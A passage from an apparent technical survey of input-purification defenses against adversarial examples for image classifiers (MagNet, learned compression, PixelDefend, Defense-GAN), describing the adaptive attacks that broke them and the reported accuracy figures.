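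But differentiating through the averaging gives (0.5, 0.5) instead of (4, −3), which is the direction of attack that the autoencoder has not removed. Lowering both pixels by slightly more than 0.05 makes the answer B again. The resulting image has zero reconstruction error, so a detector that measures this error won't flag it. In this ideal case the attacker needs a change seven times as large as before. MagNet's real autoencoders increased the required change by only 37% to 50%, so they were far from removing every off-manifold direction.

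APE-GAN, another single-pass purifier, failed in the same way. It trains a generator network to turn adversarial images into clean-looking ones, and Carlini and Wagner attacked it by including the generator in the loss. The attack succeeded on every image, and the mean change rose only from 2.04 to 2.17 on MNIST and from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10. The generator's outputs were further from the original images than the adversarial images were (a mean distance of 5.8 against 4.3), and purification made faint lines from the attack more pronounced.

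### Learned compression as a modern autoencoder purifier

Like MagNet's reformer, an image codec has an encoder that reduces the image to a compact code and a decoder that rebuilds it. In learned codecs, both are neural networks. Lossy compression discards details that people barely notice, so it might also discard adversarial changes, and researchers have tried it as a defense for almost a decade.

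Anyone can look up how a standard codec works, so its design can't be kept secret. For this reason, *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression* (2026), which concerns attacks on the codec itself, rejects gray-box evaluation and adds white-box attacks. It cites Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if everyone knows its design.

Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, attacked several codecs placed in front of ImageNet classifiers, and found that realism made the most difference. Distortion is the distance between a reconstruction and its own original. Realism describes how closely the reconstructions as a group resemble natural images. A codec trained for low distortion tends to blur the leaves of a tree, whereas one trained for realism paints in plausible leaves that may not match the real ones. The training loss weighs both against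 the length of the code:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rate}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{D} - \beta\,\mathcal{R}$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is distortion, $\mathcal{R}$ is realism, and $\beta$ is the weight on realism. Two of the codecs, MRIC and CRDR, let the user change $\beta$ within one network and so vary realism alone.

For most codecs, they ran PGD with exact gradients and two versions of BPDA, one using the identity and one using a U-Net trained to imitate the codec. They also ran an attack designed to make the reconstruction as bad as possible. For codecs with adjustable realism, they also attacked one setting of $\beta$ with gradients taken at another. The table gives the percent accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier under the most effective attack on each codec.

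| Codec, low / high realism | Natural, low | Natural, high | 4/255, low | 4/255, high | 8/255, low | 8/255, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior / HiFiC | 78.7 | 61.5 | 1.0 | 11.8 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| MRIC | 52.8 | 63.1 | 26.7 | 39.0 | 12.2 | 21.1 |
| CRDR | 46.0 | 61.7 | 16.3 | 34.5 | 8.6 | 21.2 |

Most of these attacks took ten steps. On a subset of 5,000 images, Räber and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps, and the accuracy of high-realism CRDR fell from 36.1% to 19.2% at 4/255 and from 24.4% to 6.5% at 8/255. The low-realism version fell to 7.7% and 1.5%. Its lower natural accuracy explains only part of the gap, because at 4/255 it kept 17% of its natural accuracy, while the high-realism version kept 31%.

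The single-pass argument is not enough on its own, because an attacker who can compute a gradient still has to check that it is useful. Hyperprior is a feedforward network with computable gradients, yet 400 steps of PGD at 8/255 left its accuracy at 79.2%, the same as on unmodified images. Replacing its gradient with random noise gave nearly the same result, so the true gradient carried no useful information. BPDA with the U-Net reduced accuracy to 0.02%.

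Repeated compression can also hide gradients. The same four authors had earlier reported that compressing an image many times strengthens the defense. *Keep It Real* attacked 50 rounds of JPEG compression at 8/255. The attack left 67.9% accuracy when it differentiated through all 50 rounds, but 7.1% when it differentiated through only one.

Räber and colleagues argue that the remaining robustness of the realistic codecs is real. They say realism keeps reconstructions within the range of images the classifier knows, and that the invented details obscure the adversarial signal. They note that accuracy falls close to zero at 16/255, as it should if the attack works. They also measured how much the loss varies around attacked images, and found about the same roughness with high realism (a standard deviation of 0.316) as with low realism (0.334). If realism worked by spoiling gradients, the high-realism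 surface should be rougher.

This supports the claim that realism doesn't add to gradient masking, but it doesn't show how much masking both versions share. Their loss surfaces are about six times as rough as that of the bare classifier (0.054). Attacking high-realism CRDR with gradients from a lower realism setting also reduced its accuracy at 8/255 to 21.2%, compared with 24.3% using its own gradients. The paper acknowledges that CRDR still shows some masking that standard PGD does not fully overcome. It does not test codecs based on diffusion models, the most realistic kind, because of the computation required, and it calls the result a promising step towards genuine robustness only if attacks on such models continue to fail.

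The comparison with adversarial training is less encouraging. Under ten steps of PGD at 4/255, CRDR scored 35.9%, slightly above two older adversarially trained networks at 33.2% and 28.0%. CRDR lost almost half its accuracy when the attack ran for 400 steps, and the comparison has no 400-step figures for the other two networks. Räber and colleagues also put CRDR in front of eleven leading robust classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of defenses, and it lowered the accuracy of all eleven by 4 to 6 percentage points at 4/255. They suggest that compression may discard features these classifiers rely on, or that the classifiers may have overfitted to clean images and PGD noise, and leave the question to future work.

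## PixelDefend: moving pixels towards higher likelihood

MagNet passes the image once through a small, smooth autoencoder, so an attacker can differentiate it exactly. *PixelDefend* instead rebuilds the image one colour value at a time, which takes 3,072 steps on CIFAR-10, and at each step picks the most probable value near the input value. The probabilities come from a PixelCNN, a generative model that can also compute the probability of a whole image. Song and colleagues used the PixelCNN both to detect adversarial images and to repair them.

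### How a PixelCNN scores an image

A PixelCNN processes an image in a fixed order, row by row and from left to right, with the color values of each pixel one after another. For each value $x_i$ it outputs a probability for each of the 256 possible levels, using only the values that come earlier in the order. Multiplying the probabilities of the actual values gives the likelihood of the image:

$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

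Scoring an existing image takes one pass through the network because all its values are already known. Generating an image is much slower because the network must predict the values one at a time, each from the ones before it.

The product of 3,072 probabilities is extremely small, so researchers report bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of values. Lower numbers mean more probable images. A model that gave all 256 levels the same probability would score 8. Song and colleagues trained their PixelCNN on unmodified CIFAR-10 images, and it averaged 3.0 on the test images. An increase of only 0.1 makes an image about $2^{307}$ times less probable.

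### The detection test

To turn likelihood into a test, Song and colleagues ranked the input $x'$ among the $N$ training images $x_1,\dots,x_N$:

$$p\text{-value} = \frac{1}{N+1}\Big(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[p(x_i) \le p(x')\big]\Big)$$

The sum counts the training images that are no more probable than the input. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an input with a sum of 99 has a p-value of (99 + 1)/50,001, or about 0.002. Inputs from the same distribution as the training images are equally likely to have any rank, so their p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

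For unmodified test images the p-values were almost evenly spread, which suggests that the PixelCNN had not memorized its training data. Song and colleagues then perturbed the images by up to 8/255, using several attacks on a ResNet classifier with 92% accuracy on unmodified images. The test worked best on random noise, the fast gradient sign method and iterated gradient attacks, which change images more than DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks do. The p-values for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images were also clearly uneven. The PixelCNN was trained without any information about the attacks or the classifier.

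Only 175 of the 10,000 test images scored above 4.5 bits per dimension. Adding random noise of up to 8/255 raised that number to 9,874, but the ResNet still labeled 87.3% of the noisy images correctly. Song and colleagues pointed out that the data don't guarantee this tolerance. They described a second classifier that gives the same predictions as the ResNet below 4.5 bits per dimension and guesses at random above it. They calculated that it would correctly label about 90.6% of unmodified images but only 11.0% of the noisy ones.

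They also found that the test is better at detecting perturbations that lower an image's probability than ones that raise it.

### Greedy purification

The purifier looks for the most probable image $x^*$ within a fixed distance of the input:

$$\max_{x^*} \; p(x^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x^* - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_{\text{defend}}$$

Finding the exact maximum is intractable. Song and colleagues tried a standard gradient-based optimizer on ten attacked images, with 100 random starting points for each, and most runs ended with an image less probable than the one they were meant to repair. They used a greedy method instead:

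1. Go to the next color value in the PixelCNN's order and read its level $x_i$ in the input.
2. Compute the probabilities of all 256 levels, given the values already purified.
3. Among the levels from $x_i - \varepsilon_{\text{defend}}$ to $x_i + \varepsilon_{\text{defend}}$, cut off at 0 and 255, choose the most probable one.
4. Write it into the image and continue.

The method never returns to a value it has set, so an early choice can make later values less probable. In the experiments, it still raised the likelihood much more reliably than the optimizer, though purified images remained less probable than unmodified ones.

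Suppose the purifier reaches a value at the edge of an object, and the surrounding pixels don't determine whether it belongs to the object or the background. The PixelCNN gives level 127 a probability of 0.030, level 150 a probability of 0.040, and every other level less than 0.030. The defense range is 16. In the original image the value is 128, so the purifier can choose from 112 to 144 and picks 127. If an attacker lowers the value by 8 to 120, the range is 104 to 136 and the purifier picks 127 again, which removes the attack. But if the attacker raises the value by 8 to 136, the range is 120 to 152, which includes 150. The purifier then picks 150, increasing the change from 8 to 22.

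Every input level from 111 to 133 gives an output of 127, and every level from 134 to 166 gives 150. The output is constant except for a jump of 23 between input levels 133 and 134, so its derivative is zero or undefined, as with the rounding purifier described earlier.

On CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues set the defense range to 16/255, twice the usual attack budget. They warned that a range much larger than the attack budget would turn every image into the most probable one. An adaptive version does not change images that score below 3.2 bits per dimension. Song and colleagues chose this threshold by checking accuracy under known attacks, and acknowledged that this version is not strictly independent of the attack.

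Purification is also slow, because the PixelCNN has to predict the values in sequence. With a method that stores and reuses intermediate results, PixelDefend processed 3.6 CIFAR-10 images per second on one graphics card, so the 10,000 test images take about 46 minutes.

### Reported accuracy on CIFAR-10

The table gives the percentage of images labeled correctly with a perturbation budget of 8/255. VGG is an older classifier architecture, and the iterated attack takes ten steps of 1/255.

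| Classifier and defense | Natural | Fast gradient sign | Iterated gradient | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 92 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet, trained on iterated attacks | 87 | 52 | 32 | 42 |
| ResNet + PixelDefend | 85 | 46 | 46 | 78 |
| VGG + PixelDefend | 82 | 62 | 61 | 79 |
| ResNet, trained on fast gradient sign | 91 | 91 | 7 | 0 |
| The same + PixelDefend | 88 | 68 | 69 | 84 |
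| The same + adaptive PixelDefend | 90 | 70 | 70 | 80 |

PixelDefend raised the worst-case accuracy of an ordinary ResNet from 0% to 46% but lowered its natural accuracy by seven points. Adversarial training with the fast gradient sign method alone left the network defenseless against stronger attacks, but adding PixelDefend raised its worst-case accuracy to about 70%. Song and colleagues suggested that purified images still contain traces of the attack, and that these affect an adversarially trained classifier less.

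They compared this 70% with the 32% that their own adversarially trained ResNet achieved, a weak baseline beside the 45.8% of Mądry and colleagues. PixelDefend with an ordinary ResNet nearly matched that 45.8%, but in an easier test, because the attacks in the table targeted the classifier without the purifier. The iterated attack was also no better than the one-step attack against PixelDefend, probably because its extra steps fitted the perturbation more closely to the classifier, which would see the image only after purification.

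### Why an end-to-end attack seemed impractical

Song and colleagues considered an attack on the purifier and classifier together and gave three reasons to think adversarial examples for the combination would be hard to find.

PixelDefend reports an attempt to attack the purifier by writing it out as a single differentiable network and running the iterated attack on it. The gradient vanished, and the attack returned the original images unchanged, taking about ten hours to process 100 images. The paper also argues that its optimizer's failure to raise the likelihood shows that the PixelCNN is a poor target for gradient methods in general. Finally, it argues that because the PixelCNN and the classifier were trained separately, the changes that make an image more probable should have little to do with the changes that make the classifier err, so few images should fool both.

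Only the last argument is about whether adversarial examples exist, while the others are about how hard they are to find with a particular kind of gradient. Song and colleagues released their code and invited others to attack it.

### Two attacks on the full defense

Athalye and colleagues avoided the vanishing gradient with BPDA, which approximates the purifier only when computing gradients. This attack works well on PixelDefend because PixelDefend never moves a value by more than 16/255, so its output stays close to its input. With a budget of 0.031, the attack reduced the accuracy of an ordinarily trained classifier from 95% to 9%. Song and colleagues had measured a large gain from adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier, but that gain also disappeared when measured with this stronger attack and against a stronger baseline.

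The attack fails if the substitute also replaces the purifier in the forward pass. With the identity as the substitute, this attack is PGD on the bare classifier, which is close to the test that PixelDefend had already passed.

The attack is also faster than the one Song and colleagues tried. Each step needs one run of the purifier and one gradient of the classifier. At 3.6 images per second, 100 steps take about 28 seconds per image, compared with six minutes for the attack through the whole purifier.

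Athalye and colleagues used PixelCNN++, a later model with trained weights available, instead of the original PixelCNN. PixelCNN++ describes each color value by a mixture of smooth curves, which they converted into 256 separate probabilities so that the greedy method could use them. The 9% therefore applies to their reconstruction. The difference is probably small, since Song and colleagues adapted PixelCNN++ code in the same way for their own model.

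Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, reached a similar result at about the same time without using gradients at all. Their attack, called SPSA, estimates the slope of the loss $J$ by trying random changes. It draws $n$ vectors $v_k$ whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$ and computes

$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{J(x+\delta v_k) - J(x-\delta v_k)}{2\delta}\, v_k$$

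The attacker needs only the output of the whole defended classifier at pairs of nearby points, so the purifier need not be differentiable. Because the step $\delta$ is finite, the estimate can also capture jumps like the one in the worked example, which an exact derivative misses.

Uesato and colleagues tested a faster variant of PixelDefend that raises the likelihood by gradient descent. Song and colleagues had found that gradient methods fail at this, but Uesato and colleagues got them to work by keeping the smooth curves of PixelCNN++ instead of the 256 separate probabilities. With perturbations of up to 8/255, their version labeled 75% of images correctly under the strongest of the original attacks, but only 10% under SPSA. They noted that the SPSA search took a lot of computation, and that a longer one might find still more adversarial examples.

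As a check, they ran the same attack on an adversarially trained network. Its accuracy was 51% under SPSA and 47% under a gradient attack, and SPSA succeeded where the gradient attack failed on only 0.2% of images. Gradients were therefore useful for finding that network's adversarial examples, whereas gradient attacks on PixelDefend had missed most of its adversarial examples.

### High likelihood for the wrong images

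The detection test also failed once an attacker took it into account. Uesato and colleagues set a threshold of 4.68 bits per dimension, which wrongly flagged 1% of unmodified images and caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD images. They then added the PixelCNN's score to the attack's objective, so that PGD searched for images that were both misclassified and probable. The detector caught none of the resulting images, which were on average more probable than the originals. This undermines the idea behind the purifier, because an image can have a high likelihood and still fool the classifier.

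A generative model can assign high likelihood to unfamiliar images even when no attacker is involved. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10. Glow is a flow, an invertible network that maps images to Gaussian noise and gives an exact likelihood. They tested it on photographs of house numbers from SVHN, which look nothing like the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. The house numbers averaged 2.39 bits per dimension and the CIFAR-10 test images 3.46. Fewer bits mean higher likelihood, so the model assigned much higher likelihood to the unfamiliar images. They found the same pattern with a PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder. Averaging five Glow models did not help, and images of a single constant color had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

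The effect does not work in reverse, because Glow trained on house numbers does not prefer CIFAR-10. To explain this, Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the difference in average log-likelihood between another dataset $q$ and the training data $p^*$, assuming that both have the same mean image $x_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac12 \mathrm{Tr}\big\{\nabla^2_{x_0}\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\big\}$$

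Here $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_{p^*}$ are the covariances of the two datasets. For a simplified version of Glow, the log-likelihood curves downwards around the mean, so the dataset with less variation gets the higher likelihood. SVHN has lower variance than CIFAR-10 in all three color channels (49.6 against 61.9 in the first). They say SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. As the formula predicts, they could raise the likelihood of either dataset by moving its pixels towards gray.

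This also explains why the PixelDefend test looked so good, since adversarial perturbations resemble noise, and noise adds variation. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) measured how well the likelihood of a flow trained on CIFAR-10 separates normal from corrupted images. The measure was the AUROC, the probability that the test ranks a random corrupted image as more abnormal than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance. Likelihood scored 1.00 for four kinds of added noise, 0.20 for Gaussian blur and 0.19 for altered contrast. Scores as low as the last two mean the model usually rates the corrupted image as more normal.

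Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, have the same bias. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) searched for the images to which such models give the highest likelihood and found blurry pictures and cartoon-like drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring photographs of faces always raised their likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. A purifier like PixelDefend, which moves images towards higher likelihood, may therefore mostly smooth them. Smoothing removes noise-like perturbations, but it can also remove detail that the classifier needs.

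### Attempts to repair the likelihood test

One explanation is that the most probable image is not a typical one. In a standard Gaussian distribution with $d$ dimensions, the density is highest at the origin, but almost all samples lie at a distance of about $\sqrt d$ from it, as *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) explains. For the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, that distance is about 55. Nalisnick's follow-up, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), reports that a model of clothing images assigns a higher likelihood to an all-black image than to any other input tested, yet never generates one. The paper therefore proposes flagging images with unusually high likelihood as well as those with unusually low likelihood.

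Another repair corrects for an image's simplicity, measured by its compressed file size. Bomatter and colleagues compared both repairs with their own method, SITN, which runs a flow backwards to turn the image into noise and checks whether the result looks like independent Gaussian draws. The table shows each method's AUROC. CelebA is a dataset of celebrity portraits, here reduced to the size of CIFAR-10 images.

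| Training data | Other dataset | Likelihood | Typicality | Complexity correction | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.615 | 0.671 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.077 | 0.986 |

Typicality fixes the best-known failure but does worse than chance on portraits, whose likelihoods overlap with those of CIFAR-10. The complexity correction fails badly when the training data are portraits. SITN is the most consistent, but it wrongly flags some ordinary CIFAR-10 images with large plain backgrounds and scores only 0.60 on altered contrast.

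These comparisons used other datasets and common corruptions, which are easier tests than an attacker. An attacker who can raise an adversarial image's likelihood above that of the original can presumably also stop at the average likelihood, where the typicality test would not flag the image.

It is also unclear whether better generative models would solve the problem. Bomatter and colleagues cite work that attributes it to errors in the models' estimates rather than the typical-set effect, in which case better models could help. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) is more pessimistic. It describes a generative model of ImageNet features, built from Gaussian distributions, that fitted the training data well. Gradually replacing the learned covariance with a trivial one worsened the fit but steadily improved the detection of abnormal images. The paper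 also found that a modern diffusion model can fail catastrophically at the task.

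## Defense-GAN: searching a generator's latent space

PixelDefend relies on a model that scores images, but many images that should have scored low turned out to score high. *Defense-GAN* uses a generator network instead, replacing each input with the closest image the generator can produce and classifying that image. Samangouei and colleagues reasoned that the generator's output should not contain the attacker's changes, because the generator had learned only from unmodified images.

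### The generator and the search

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$, called the latent code, into an image. The discriminator $D$ receives real and generated images and learns to tell them apart, while the generator learns to make this harder. Samangouei and colleagues used the Wasserstein form of the training objective:

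$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z}[D(G(z))]$$

Training raises the discriminator's scores on real images and lowers them on generated ones, while adjusting the generator to raise the scores of its own images. The latent code has far fewer entries than an image has pixels, so the images that $G$ can produce form a thin set among all possible images. Defense-GAN uses this set, the generator's range, as its model of the data manifold.

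At test time, the generator's weights stay fixed and the purifier searches for a code:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z)-x\|_2^2, \qquad T(x) = G(z^*)$$

1. Draw $R$ random codes.
2. From each one, take $L$ steps of gradient descent on the squared distance between $G(z)$ and the input.
3. Keep the code whose image is closest to the input.
4. Give that image to the classifier.

The distance between the generated image and the input has many local minima as a function of $z$, so a single search can get stuck on an image that looks little like the input. Random restarts make this less likely. Unlike PixelDefend, which changes each color value by at most a fixed amount, Defense-GAN doesn't limit how far the purified image can be from the input.

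The defender can train the classifier on the original images or on the generator's reconstructions. In principle the two should perform equally well, and on MNIST they nearly did. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grayscale pictures of clothing, a classifier trained on reconstructions had a natural accuracy of about 91% with Defense-GAN, compared with 84% for one trained on originals. Adding Defense-GAN to a deployed model can therefore reduce accuracy unless the defender also retrains the classifier. All the Defense-GAN figures from Samangouei and colleagues below are for classifiers trained on reconstructions.

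### The argument that clean images survive

Samangouei and colleagues showed that the Wasserstein objective reaches its optimum only when the generator's distribution matches the data distribution, except on a set of images too small to matter. They also cited an earlier result of their own. If both networks are large enough and training converges, the average distance from a real image to the nearest image in the generator's range shrinks to zero as the number of training steps $t$ grows:

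$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\Big[\min_z \|G_t(z)-x\|_2\Big] \longrightarrow 0$$

A perfect search would then return every clean image almost unchanged, and purification would not reduce natural accuracy. For adversarial images, Defense-GAN offers only the hypothesis that the perturbation follows a different distribution from the training images, so the generator will not reproduce it.

The limit concerns only whether a good code exists, so it doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find one. According to *A Linearly Convergent GAN Inversion-based Algorithm for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (2023), earlier theory on this search covered only generators with random or nearly random weights, which a trained generator does not have.

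In practice, Defense-GAN can also be far from this limit. *Invert and Defend* (Lin, Samangouei and colleagues, 2019) tested it on CIFAR-10, which the original paper had not done, and found that natural accuracy fell from 95% to 44%. That is lower than the 45.8% accuracy of an adversarially trained network under attack.

### Reported accuracy on digits, clothing and faces

Samangouei and colleagues tested four classifiers on each dataset. Most tests used the fast gradient sign method (one gradient step) with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3, almost a third of the range of a pixel value. The Carlini-Wagner $\ell_2$ attack had no limit on perturbation size. In the black-box test, the attacker began with 150 images, used the target classifier to label them and some synthetic variations, trained a substitute network on these labels, and attacked the substitute. The table gives the range of accuracy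 in percent.

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, no defense | 96–100 | 75–93 | 95–97 |
| White-box fast gradient sign, no defense | 2–33 | 8–14 | 5–10 |
| White-box fast gradient sign, Defense-GAN | 96–99 | 63–90 | 91–93 |
| White-box Carlini-Wagner, Defense-GAN | 92–99 | not compared here | 75–82 |
| Black-box fast gradient sign, Defense-GAN | 88–94 | 37–59 | not tested |

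The CelebA task was to tell men from women in portraits of 64 × 64 pixels. Defense-GAN used 200 steps on all three datasets, with only two starts per image on CelebA and ten on the others. It beat MagNet in all of these white-box tests. It also beat adversarial training by a wide margin under the Carlini-Wagner attack, but that baseline had trained only on one-step attacks, and such training had already failed against stronger attacks in the PixelDefend experiments.

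Accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was low partly because the perturbation budget was so large. At 0.3, people also find it hard to recognize the clothes. In a separate black-box test, reducing the budget to 0.1 raised accuracy from 51.3% to 88.4% on Fashion-MNIST and from 93.1% to 98.6% on MNIST.

### How far the search should go

The number of steps and starts strongly affects accuracy. The table shows this for one MNIST classifier under the same black-box attack, with a budget of 0.3.

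| Steps $L$ | Starts $R$ | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 92.7% | 79.6% |
| 100 | 10 | 97.3% | 89.5% |
| 400 | 10 | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| 800 | 10 | 99.3% | 93.2% |
| 1,600 | 10 | 99.6% | 90.8% |
| 100 | 1 | 70.4% | 53.3% |
| 100 | 5 | 95.2% | 82.0% |
| 100 | 20 | 99.7% | 94.6% |

More starts help in both columns, because each one is another chance to avoid a bad local minimum. More steps always help on clean images, but under attack they help only up to a point and then hurt. Samangouei and colleagues explain that a long search begins to reproduce parts of the perturbation as well as the digit.

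For example, suppose a toy generator turns two latent numbers into the two-pixel image $(z_1, 0.1z_2)$, and the search starts with both numbers at zero. With a step size of 0.25, each step of gradient descent closes half the remaining gap in the first pixel but only 0.5% of the gap in the second. After 10 steps, the first pixel is almost exact, but the second has covered only about 5% of the distance. After 1,600 steps, both match the input. If an attacker changed the second pixel, a long search would therefore copy the change, while a short one would mostly leave it out. But a short search also loses genuine detail in the second pixel, so it reconstructs clean images less accurately.

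The purifier therefore removes the perturbation partly because it stops early, and the best stopping point depends on the images and the attack. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy under attack peaked at 800 steps rather than 400. Samangouei and colleagues acknowledge that choosing $L$ and $R$ without knowing the attack may be hard. An attacker who knows the stopping point can also place the perturbation where the search recovers it first, which in the toy example is the first pixel.

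### Detection and running time

Like MagNet, Defense-GAN can also reject images that it reconstructs badly. The detector flags an input as an attack if

$$\|G(z^*)-x\|_2^2 > \theta$$

for a threshold $\theta$ that the defender chooses. It worked best when the search used many steps and especially many starts, since a failed search on a clean image also gives a large error. With small perturbations, it was hard to catch attacks without also flagging many clean images.

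Lin and colleagues later measured the distance between the classifier's internal features for the input and for its reconstruction, instead of the distance between pixels. With their own, more accurate search, this distance separated one-step attacks from clean images almost perfectly on MNIST (AUROC 0.999) and fairly well on CIFAR-10 (0.81). Its performance was close to chance against an attack that computed gradients through the generator, with an AUROC of 0.55 on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CelebA.

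With 200 steps and ten starts, purification took about 0.68 seconds per image on one 2015-era graphics card. Time grows in proportion to the number of steps. Starts can run in parallel, so twenty took only about 50% longer than one. Samangouei and colleagues considered these times acceptable for most applications.

### The unrolling argument and its warning signs

To attack the defended classifier with exact gradients, an attacker needs the derivative of the final code with respect to the input image. Each step of the search depends on the previous one:

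$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta_t \nabla_z \|G(z_t)-x\|_2^2$$

The attacker must unroll the search loop and backpropagate through all $L$ steps, each of which involves second derivatives of the generator. Samangouei and colleagues argued that this makes Defense-GAN resistant to gradient attacks, and more so as $L$ grows. As evidence, they reported that one classifier's accuracy under a white-box one-step attack was 94.7% with 25 search steps and 98.8% with 200.

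The extra steps in that comparison may simply have improved the reconstructions without making the attack any harder. A 25-step search reconstructs even clean images poorly. For another of their classifiers, accuracy on clean images rose from 92.7% at 25 steps to 98.6% at 200, a larger gain than the one they attributed to the loop.

Athalye and colleagues noticed that the Carlini-Wagner attack caused errors on only 30% of images for the most vulnerable classifier and under 5% for the strongest, even though it has no limit on the size of the change. An attacker with no limit can submit a picture of a different digit, so the attack must have missed successful inputs that exist for practically every image. Athalye and colleagues concluded that unrolling the search breaks the gradients.

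The accuracy figures contain another warning sign, because Defense-GAN did better against white-box attacks than against black-box ones. On MNIST, classifier A kept 98.8% accuracy when the attacker knew everything (white-box), but only 93.1% when the attacker used images made for a substitute network (black-box). On Fashion-MNIST the figures were 87.9% and 58.6%, with the same attack method and budget. White-box attacks are usually stronger, as they were on Fashion-MNIST without Defense-GAN, where accuracy was 10.2% under the white-box attack and 51.3% under the black-box attack. The higher white-box figures therefore overstate the defense's robustness.

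Samangouei and colleagues also gave the attacker the random starting codes and found that this made little difference. If the gradients were useless to begin with, this result provides little evidence about whether keeping the codes secret helps.

### Adversarial images inside the generator's range

Athalye and colleagues avoided the loop by searching for adversarial images among those the generator can produce. They solved

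$$\min_z \; \|G(z)-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(G(z))$$

where $\ell$ is small when the classifier mislabels $G(z)$ and $c$ sets the balance between fooling the classifier and staying close to the original. They started from the code whose image was closest to $x$ and took 50,000 gradient steps, which needed less than a minute per image.

The attack succeeded on every image. It needed a mean $\ell_2$ change of 0.0027 in the paper's per-pixel units, compared with 0.0019 for the undefended classifier. These correspond to lengths of about 2.1 and 1.45. A perfect projector would leave these images unchanged, so an ideal Defense-GAN would have raised the required change by about 46%. That is not much more than the 37% that MagNet achieved on MNIST against a harder, targeted attack.

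When Athalye and colleagues gave the same images to the real Defense-GAN, the attack failed. Defense-GAN's search starts from random codes and stops before reaching the exact minimum, so it returns a nearby but different image, which the classifier often labels correctly. They therefore used BPDA with the identity function, as they had against PixelDefend. This reduced accuracy to 55% with changes of up to 0.0051 per pixel, or a total length of about 4.0, which is nearly three times what the attacker needs on average without a defense.

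### Whether imperfect projection counts as robustness

Arguably, 55% was a legitimate result. An attacker has to fool the system that the defender runs, including its inaccurate search, and the definition of robust accuracy does not depend on why an attack fails.

But the errors that protected Defense-GAN are ones its design tries to remove. The argument that it keeps good natural accuracy assumes that the search finds the closest image in the generator's range, and the better the search does this, the more reliably it passes the attacker's images to the classifier. A better generator, more starts or a better optimizer could each weaken the defense. Athalye and colleagues took this view in their summary, listing the underlying principle at 0% accuracy and attributing the 55% to imperfections.

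The protection also depends on which latent point the search finds, and that point varies from run to run. An attacker can deal with random variation by averaging over it, but in 2018 it was not known whether this would work against Defense-GAN. Carlini posed a complete break of the defense as a challenge in a conference talk that year.

### Averaging over the projection's errors

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, had studied nearly the same defense at the same time as Athalye and colleagues, and a 2019 revision of their paper completed the break. Given an image $x$ with true label $\ell$, they searched for a code whose image fools the classifier even after random noise has moved it:

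$$\max_z \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\max_{\ell'\ne\ell} C_{\ell'}(u) - C_{\ell}(u)\Big], \qquad u = G(z) + \sigma\frac{\tau}{\|\tau\|_2}, \qquad \text{subject to } \frac{\|G(z)-x\|_2}{784} \le 0.0051$$

Here $C$ gives the classifier's logits, $\tau$ is Gaussian noise, $\sigma$ is the length of the noise after rescaling, and 784 is the number of pixels in a digit image. At each step the attack averages the loss over 100 noise draws, as in expectation over transformation. It enforces the budget with a penalty whose weight it adjusts as it runs.

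The noise simulates the errors of the defender's search. If the classifier is wrong only at $G(z)$, a purifier that returns a slightly different image can restore the right label. An image that scores well on this objective has neighbors that the classifier also gets wrong, so the purifier can return any of them and the label will still be wrong. The attack needs one projection to find its starting point and never differentiates through the defender's search, so a longer search does not make the attack's gradient harder to compute.

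Jalal and colleagues tested two versions of Defense-GAN on the full MNIST test set. One used the settings of Athalye and colleagues, with 20,000 search steps and 20 starts, and the other used the original 200 steps and 10 starts. Against the 200-step version, whose output varies more between runs, they tried six noise lengths from 1 to 3.5 for each image.

| Attack | Search under attack | $\ell_2$ change | Accuracy left on MNIST |
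|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, original evaluation | 200 steps, 10 starts | no limit | 92–99% |
| Search in the generator's range | perfect projection assumed | 2.1 on average | 0% |
| BPDA | 20,000 steps, 20 starts | up to 4.0 | 55% |
| Search in the range with averaged noise | 20,000 steps, 20 starts | up to 4.0 | 3% |
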